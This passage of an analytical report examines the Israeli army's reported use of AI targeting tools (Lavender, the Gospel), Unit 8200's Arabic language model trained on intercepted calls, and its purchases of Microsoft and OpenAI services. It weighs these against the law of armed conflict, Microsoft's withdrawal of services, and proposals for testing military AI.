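The Post also reported a long argument inside the army. Former commanders had worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in Unit 8200 under its commander, Yossi Sariel. They also complained that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a recommendation can't give it extra scrutiny, so his separate decision, one of the IDF's safeguards, is weaker than it appears. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

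In mid-2024, before either investigation appeared, Noah Sylvia wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. This is still true of the software but less true of the orders, which people can describe and journalists can check without seeing any code. Sylvia also saw no reason to doubt the army's estimates of civilian deaths, given the quality of its intelligence, but Kingsley's account of the model now gives several reasons to doubt them.

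### What the share of fighters among the dead can show

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified Israeli intelligence database. In May 2025 the database listed 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, 7,330 certainly and the rest probably. Gaza's health ministry had counted 53,000 dead by then, so fighters listed in the database made up about 17 percent of the dead.

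The true share of fighters could be higher, because the database leaves out fighters the army killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. It could also be lower, because the ministry's count probably misses many deaths. The army confirmed that the database exists and at first did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later it asked to "rephrase" its statement and called the figures incorrect, without explaining why.

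The 53,000 dead include people killed by shelling, ground troops and strikes on buildings that had nothing to do with Lavender, so the 83 percent figure is not Lavender's error rate. Even in strikes on homes, the share of fighters among the dead depends mostly on how many other people were there. If Lavender never made a mistake and every strike killed one fighter and five relatives, fighters would be 17 percent of the dead. If Lavender were wrong 10 percent of the time and the strikes killed the same number of people, the share would fall only to 15 percent.

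The army could also use the database to help measure Lavender's accuracy. According to the sources, the names in the database come from documents that the army acquired from the armed groups. Comparing those names with the people Lavender marked in 2023 would be a better test than the army's original sample. Nobody has published such a comparison.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

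Three duties in the law of armed conflict apply to these strikes. Distinction requires an army to attack only fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires an army to do what is feasible to verify its target and reduce civilian harm, including through its choice of weapon and timing.

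On distinction, Andersin argues that software such as Lavender finds correlations, while deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires judging his actions and intentions in context. This argument is convincing for civilians who sometimes help an armed group, but less so for the narrower claim that a man is a member of Hamas's military wing, which is what Lavender reportedly estimates. Her point about opacity applies to both, because an officer who can't see why the software marked someone has little basis for deciding whether the result is right.

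The law also says that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out in its discussion of Lavender. It doesn't say what percentage of doubt is too much. But an officer must apply the rule to each person individually, and "statistically it's fine" describes only the accuracy of the list as a whole.

Proportionality depends on what a commander expected before the strike, so a high death toll doesn't prove a violation. The reported fixed limits on civilian deaths are more troubling. According to Dawn, Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, said many strikes would be war crimes if the army did allow 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant. The army could reply that 20 was a ceiling and that officers still had to weigh each strike below it. Sylvia notes that American forces used cut-off numbers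 in Iraq and Afghanistan, although he finds Israel's much higher. The officers claim that the allowance applied to anyone marked as a junior militant, regardless of rank or importance. They also claim that nobody weighed the individual strikes, which would mean the army broke its own procedures as well.

Andersin concludes that commanders need enough time to verify what software recommends. Whether the army took sufficient precautions depends largely on whether more time was available. Kingsley reported that in the most careful cases, officers hacked a target's phone to hear who was near him, or spent more than an hour tracing the phones of a building's other residents. They often lacked the time to do this for junior militants because they were pursuing so many. A militant asleep at home rarely has to be attacked immediately, so at least some of that time pressure came from the army's own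 demand for targets.

### Rules or software

Some experts think the attention to AI is misplaced. In *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors*, Harding quotes David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as saying that if things were going wrong it was because "human beings have the wrong rules". Israeli experts cited in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024) say the Gospel and Lavender are used at the "very preliminary stages" of producing a target.

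The al-Najjar case supports Omand's view. The army had also bombed al-Najjar's home in 2014. That time it phoned the neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In 2023 it gave no warning. An order issued on 7 October had made such warnings optional. The army also didn't need Lavender to identify al-Najjar as a militant, because he was a commander it had tried to kill nine years earlier.

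The order allowing 20 civilian deaths also came about two weeks before the wholesale adoption of Lavender's lists. But the same order let officers pursue the lowest-ranking fighters, most of whom the army couldn't identify by hand, so it used software to list people to attack. C., one of +972 Magazine's sources, said that if one strike fell through, officers moved on to the next target because there were "another 36,000 waiting". Omand is right that none of this requires a malfunction, since a system is working as intended if its users have accepted its error rate.

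GRIP (2025), a Belgian research group, concedes that it is impossible to say how much destruction there would have been without AI. But the officers' testimony shows how much the rules mattered. B. said that when the limit for a junior militant fell to five, attacking became "really difficult" because officers could no longer bomb a house with the whole family inside. The army then raised the limit again.

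## Unit 8200's Arabic language model and commercial AI

The Gospel and Lavender each do one fairly narrow job. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was building a much more general tool, a large language model trained on intercepted calls and messages in spoken Arabic so that officers could ask it questions about particular people.

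### Why the unit built its own model

The project began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, described its origins at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024. The army set up a team to look for military uses of the new technology. He said, perhaps half jokingly, that the first idea was to replace all intelligence officers with AI agents that would read everything every five minutes and "predict who the next terrorist will be".

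OpenAI rejected Unit 8200's request for direct access to its model and would not let the unit install the model on its offline internal network. An ordinary ChatGPT account would not have worked because every question would have sent intelligence to OpenAI's servers. Ori Goshen, who co-leads the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, said a security agency has to find a way to run AI inside a closed system.

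According to Sayedoff, the existing models also could process only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official letters, and not the dialects people speak. A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, so it does badly with speech that people rarely write down. Unit 8200 had a huge supply of such speech, and Sayedoff said the team tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". The Jerusalem Post specifies Palestinian and Lebanese dialects.

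One source said that even ordinary calls were useful for training the model, such as a person phoning a friend to say he is waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore that call, but for training a model "it's gold". The unit therefore had a reason to keep the conversations of people it did not suspect of anything. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using such people's private information to train a tool that could later help cast suspicion.

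One source put the training data at 100 billion words, only part of it from surveillance. At 150 words a minute, that is about 11 million hours of speech, or two hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The dataset is small for a language model. Meta trained Llama 3, which anyone could download from 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. Unit 8200 may therefore have trained an existing open model further on Arabic, but the sources don't describe the method.

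The team made little progress until the war, when the army called up reservists who worked on language models at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Goshen confirmed that AI21 Labs employees also took part during their reserve duty. Google said its employees' reserve work "is not connected to Google". Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

### What is known about its use

The evidence that the model exists is strong. Three Israeli security sources with knowledge of its development confirmed it, Sayedoff spoke about it under his own name, and the IDF did not deny it. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the March 2025 investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed it.

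Later reporting suggests that the model has had at least some use. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a New York Times investigation of April 2025, based on interviews with nine Israeli and American security officials. It describes an Arabic model for a chatbot that analyses text messages and social media posts. The Times reported that officers used the chatbot to gauge public reaction after Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, in September 2024. The chatbot probably used Unit 8200's model or an early version of it. But gauging public reaction is a different task from establishing whether two people have ever met, where an error is more likely to put someone in prison.

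Little has come out about the model since. +972 Magazine's *Yuval Abraham Archives*, a list of the lead reporter's articles, includes no follow-up on it between August 2025 and September 2026.

The army also has other language tools, which are easy to confuse with this one.

| Tool | Origin | Reported use | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic large language model | Unit 8200 | Answering questions about individuals | In training in late 2024; some chatbot use reported |
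| Smaller language models | Used by Unit 8200 | Transcribing, translating and flagging conversations | In use by March 2025 |
| Genie | The army's computing directorate, using open-source models | Answering commanders' questions about operations | Trial version in command centres |
| GPT-4 and translation services | OpenAI and Microsoft | Not specified in the purchase records | In use during the war |

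Genie is a useful comparison because its developers have explained how they try to limit mistakes. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Captain D. told Wullman, in *Like ChatGPT, only secret*, that Genie draws only on approved sources and gives references. An officer with time to open the documents can therefore check an answer. Nobody has said whether Unit 8200's model works the same way.

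Without such a check, invented answers are a serious danger. Goshen was enthusiastic about a chatbot that could tell an officer whether two people had ever met, but warned that language models often produce answers that make no sense. Campbell called them "guessing machines" and worried that their guesses could incriminate people. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, thought such a tool might detect threats people would miss but could also draw false connections.

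The IDF did not answer specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the subject. It said only that any use of technology goes through a rigorous process led by professionals, to ensure "maximum accuracy". The Guardian's *Israeli military reservists using expertise gained at Google, Meta and Microsoft* (2025) also records no answer on inaccuracy, bias or privacy.

### The smaller models and arrests in the West Bank

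The smaller models have had a more immediate effect, according to +972 Magazine's sources. They transcribe calls, translate spoken Arabic into Hebrew and search for keywords. Two sources said the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers. One described a model that looks for words indicating "troublemaking" and said the army had used language models to predict who might throw stones during raids on villages.

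Translation also changed who could choose suspects. Commanders in the West Bank, who had depended on Unit 8200's language centres or their own Arabic, could now read raw intelligence in Hebrew and pick people from a growing list. One source said the only reason for the arrests was sometimes that a division commander wanted 100 a month.

Several sources said a vague suspicion could be enough for an arrest, because Israel can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for renewable six-month periods, without charge or trial, on evidence it doesn't disclose. They were therefore less worried about the models' accuracy than about the number of arrests the models made possible. Even an accurate translation would put a man on the list if he had said on the phone that he hated the soldiers.

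The sources say that the models, together with mass surveillance, made arrests significantly more frequent, but they give no figures. The war also changed the army's policy and the level of violence in the West Bank, so it is impossible to say how much of any increase came from software. The claim that language tools made arrests easier is better supported than any estimate of how many people were imprisoned because of them.

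Sylvia does not consider the large language model the army's most dangerous use of AI. That seems right for the period these reports cover, when Lavender was reportedly marking people for bombing and the large model was mostly in training. In the West Bank, though, even the smaller tools could lead to people losing their freedom.

### What the army bought

Not long after OpenAI's refusal, the army began buying GPT-4 through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in August 2023, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* (January 2025). OpenAI's terms prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, but it is unclear whether those terms bound Microsoft's customers. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the IDF, which is consistent with the army buying its models from Microsoft.

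By March 2024 the army's monthly consumption of Azure's AI services was 64 times higher than in the month before the war, according to the leaked records. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that use in the same month was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack. The two investigations used different baselines and may have counted different services. Both multiples start from a low base, since the army had only just begun buying GPT-4, and neither investigation published the absolute amount. The figures show a sharp increase but don't measure how important the services were to the war.

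Translation accounted for about half of the AI consumption in the first year of the war, and GPT-4 for about a quarter. Around a third of the purchases were for systems isolated from the internet, which makes intelligence or combat use more likely. The records don't show whether GPT-4 ran on those systems. Ofek, which manages the air force's target bank, was among the units that bought Azure services.

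The most direct account of a link with targeting comes from an intelligence officer who told the Associated Press that the army uses Azure to compile transcribed and translated surveillance. He said he searches it for particular terms and for passages in which people give each other directions, which the army can then compare with its own AI systems to pinpoint locations. An officer who had used Lavender also told the agency that it ranks people from 0 to 100, partly on family ties and intercepted phone calls. This supports the earlier accounts of a rating, unless he was one of their sources. It also suggests that a mistranslated call could do harm by raising a person's rating.

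One officer described two mistakes. In the first, a machine mistranslated an Arabic word that can mean either "payment" or the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it before people who had only talked about payments could end up on target lists. In the second, the only incriminating evidence in several people's files was a spreadsheet titled "finals", which was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students.

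Neither example establishes an error by a commercial model, though critics often cite both against commercial AI. The Associated Press doesn't identify the program that mistranslated the word, and the spreadsheet case involved wrong data in people's files. The AP investigation notes that OpenAI's transcription model Whisper can invent text that nobody said, but the records it reviewed don't show which OpenAI models the army used. An internal audit found that some of the army's own systems for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald.

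The IDF says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. This safeguard is useful, but the "payment" case shows that it can fail. A reviewer may notice when a bad translation makes an innocent call look suspicious, but probably nobody will ever read a dangerous call that was mistranslated as innocent.

### The calls on Microsoft's servers

Unit 8200 also used Azure to store the calls themselves. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. The unit then built a system there that stored recordings of millions of mobile phone calls made by Palestinians each day. This is hard to reconcile with the army's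 August 2024 statement that it does not transfer classified information to civilian providers.

Microsoft's position changed during 2025. In May it said that an internal review had found "no evidence" that the army used Azure to target or harm people (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). After the August report on the stored calls, it hired a law firm to investigate and noted that its standard terms prohibit storing data from mass surveillance of civilians (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

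According to Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025), Microsoft found evidence supporting parts of the reporting without looking at the customer's content. The company could see how much storage a customer used and where, but its findings cannot show whose voices were in the recordings. The May and September findings also concerned different questions. Microsoft withdrew the services over surveillance and never said it had found them being used to select targets.

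Microsoft's withdrawal showed that a supplier can enforce its terms against an army, but it may have had little effect on Unit 8200. The calls had been stored in a Dutch data centre, and the unit planned to move them to Amazon, according to Guardian reporting collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amnesty International points out that Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with other products. Amazon and Google may have less freedom than Microsoft to enforce their terms. In October 2025 +972 Magazine reported that both had agreed to disregard their own terms of service to win Project Nimbus, Israel's $1.2 billion government cloud contract.

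### The argument over commercial models

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that the news agency's findings were the first confirmation of commercial AI models being used directly in warfare. A few months earlier, *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, had argued that governments were worrying about the wrong military danger. It said that policy on commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies sell for many uses, concentrated on whether they could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance and target selection.

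The paper also argues that companies train their models on personal information and have no reliable way to stop that information from contributing to surveillance or targeting, including by a country's enemies. It also argues that commercial models give attackers new ways into the military systems that use them, for example by planting corrupted text where a company will collect it for training. The paper concludes that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data completely separate from commercial models.

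The Israeli evidence strongly supports the paper's complaint about priorities, but it gives less support to the proposed remedy of separating armies from commercial models. Unit 8200 built its model, trained on intercepted calls, after a company had refused to help. Separation would not have stopped that project and might encourage more like it. It would have affected the Azure purchases, but those seem to have been largely for translation, and the army's own Arabic tools weren't obviously better.

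Lavender's reported error rate of 10 percent is also a poor guide to how often a language model would be wrong. Lavender answered one question about each person, so the army could check a sample and calculate a single error rate, however imperfect. A language model answers any question an officer types, and it might translate a call well but invent a meeting between two people. Its answers can also change with the wording of the question, so no single error rate could describe it.

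The problems with how people use the software carry over much more readily to a language model. A commander who wants 100 arrests a month can find names with either a list of ratings or a chatbot. The cursory review that officers described with Lavender could happen just as easily with a written summary, and a fluent paragraph might be even more persuasive than a number. But a language model that cites the original call gives a careful officer something to check, which a bare rating does not.

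It is also very hard to trace a death to a particular model. In November 2023 an Israeli strike on a car in southern Lebanon killed three girls and their grandmother. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that AI had probably identified a residence, but that the error could have happened at any stage. The army denied using AI during the strike itself and would not say whether AI had helped select the target. The role of a commercial model has also not been established in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek. The American targeting system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

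Testing models before military use is a more modest remedy than separation, and the Israeli cases are a good reason for it. A useful test would use real calls in the relevant dialects, translated by experts, and include slang and words with two meanings, such as the one for "payment". It would measure how often the model's mistakes make an innocent person look suspicious, and how many of those mistakes reviewers catch when working at wartime speed. The army would have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model, since results for one version may not hold for the next.

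The main objection is that the calls are secret, so neither the supplier nor an outside laboratory could easily run the test, and an army that tests its own tools has an incentive to pass them. An auditor with security clearance who is independent of the unit using the model could reduce that problem. Delay is a weaker objection for translation tools, because an army can prepare most of the test material in peacetime. A test like this would probably have caught the "payment" error without relying on an officer who happened to be in the room, but it wouldn't prevent a commander from demanding 100 arrests.
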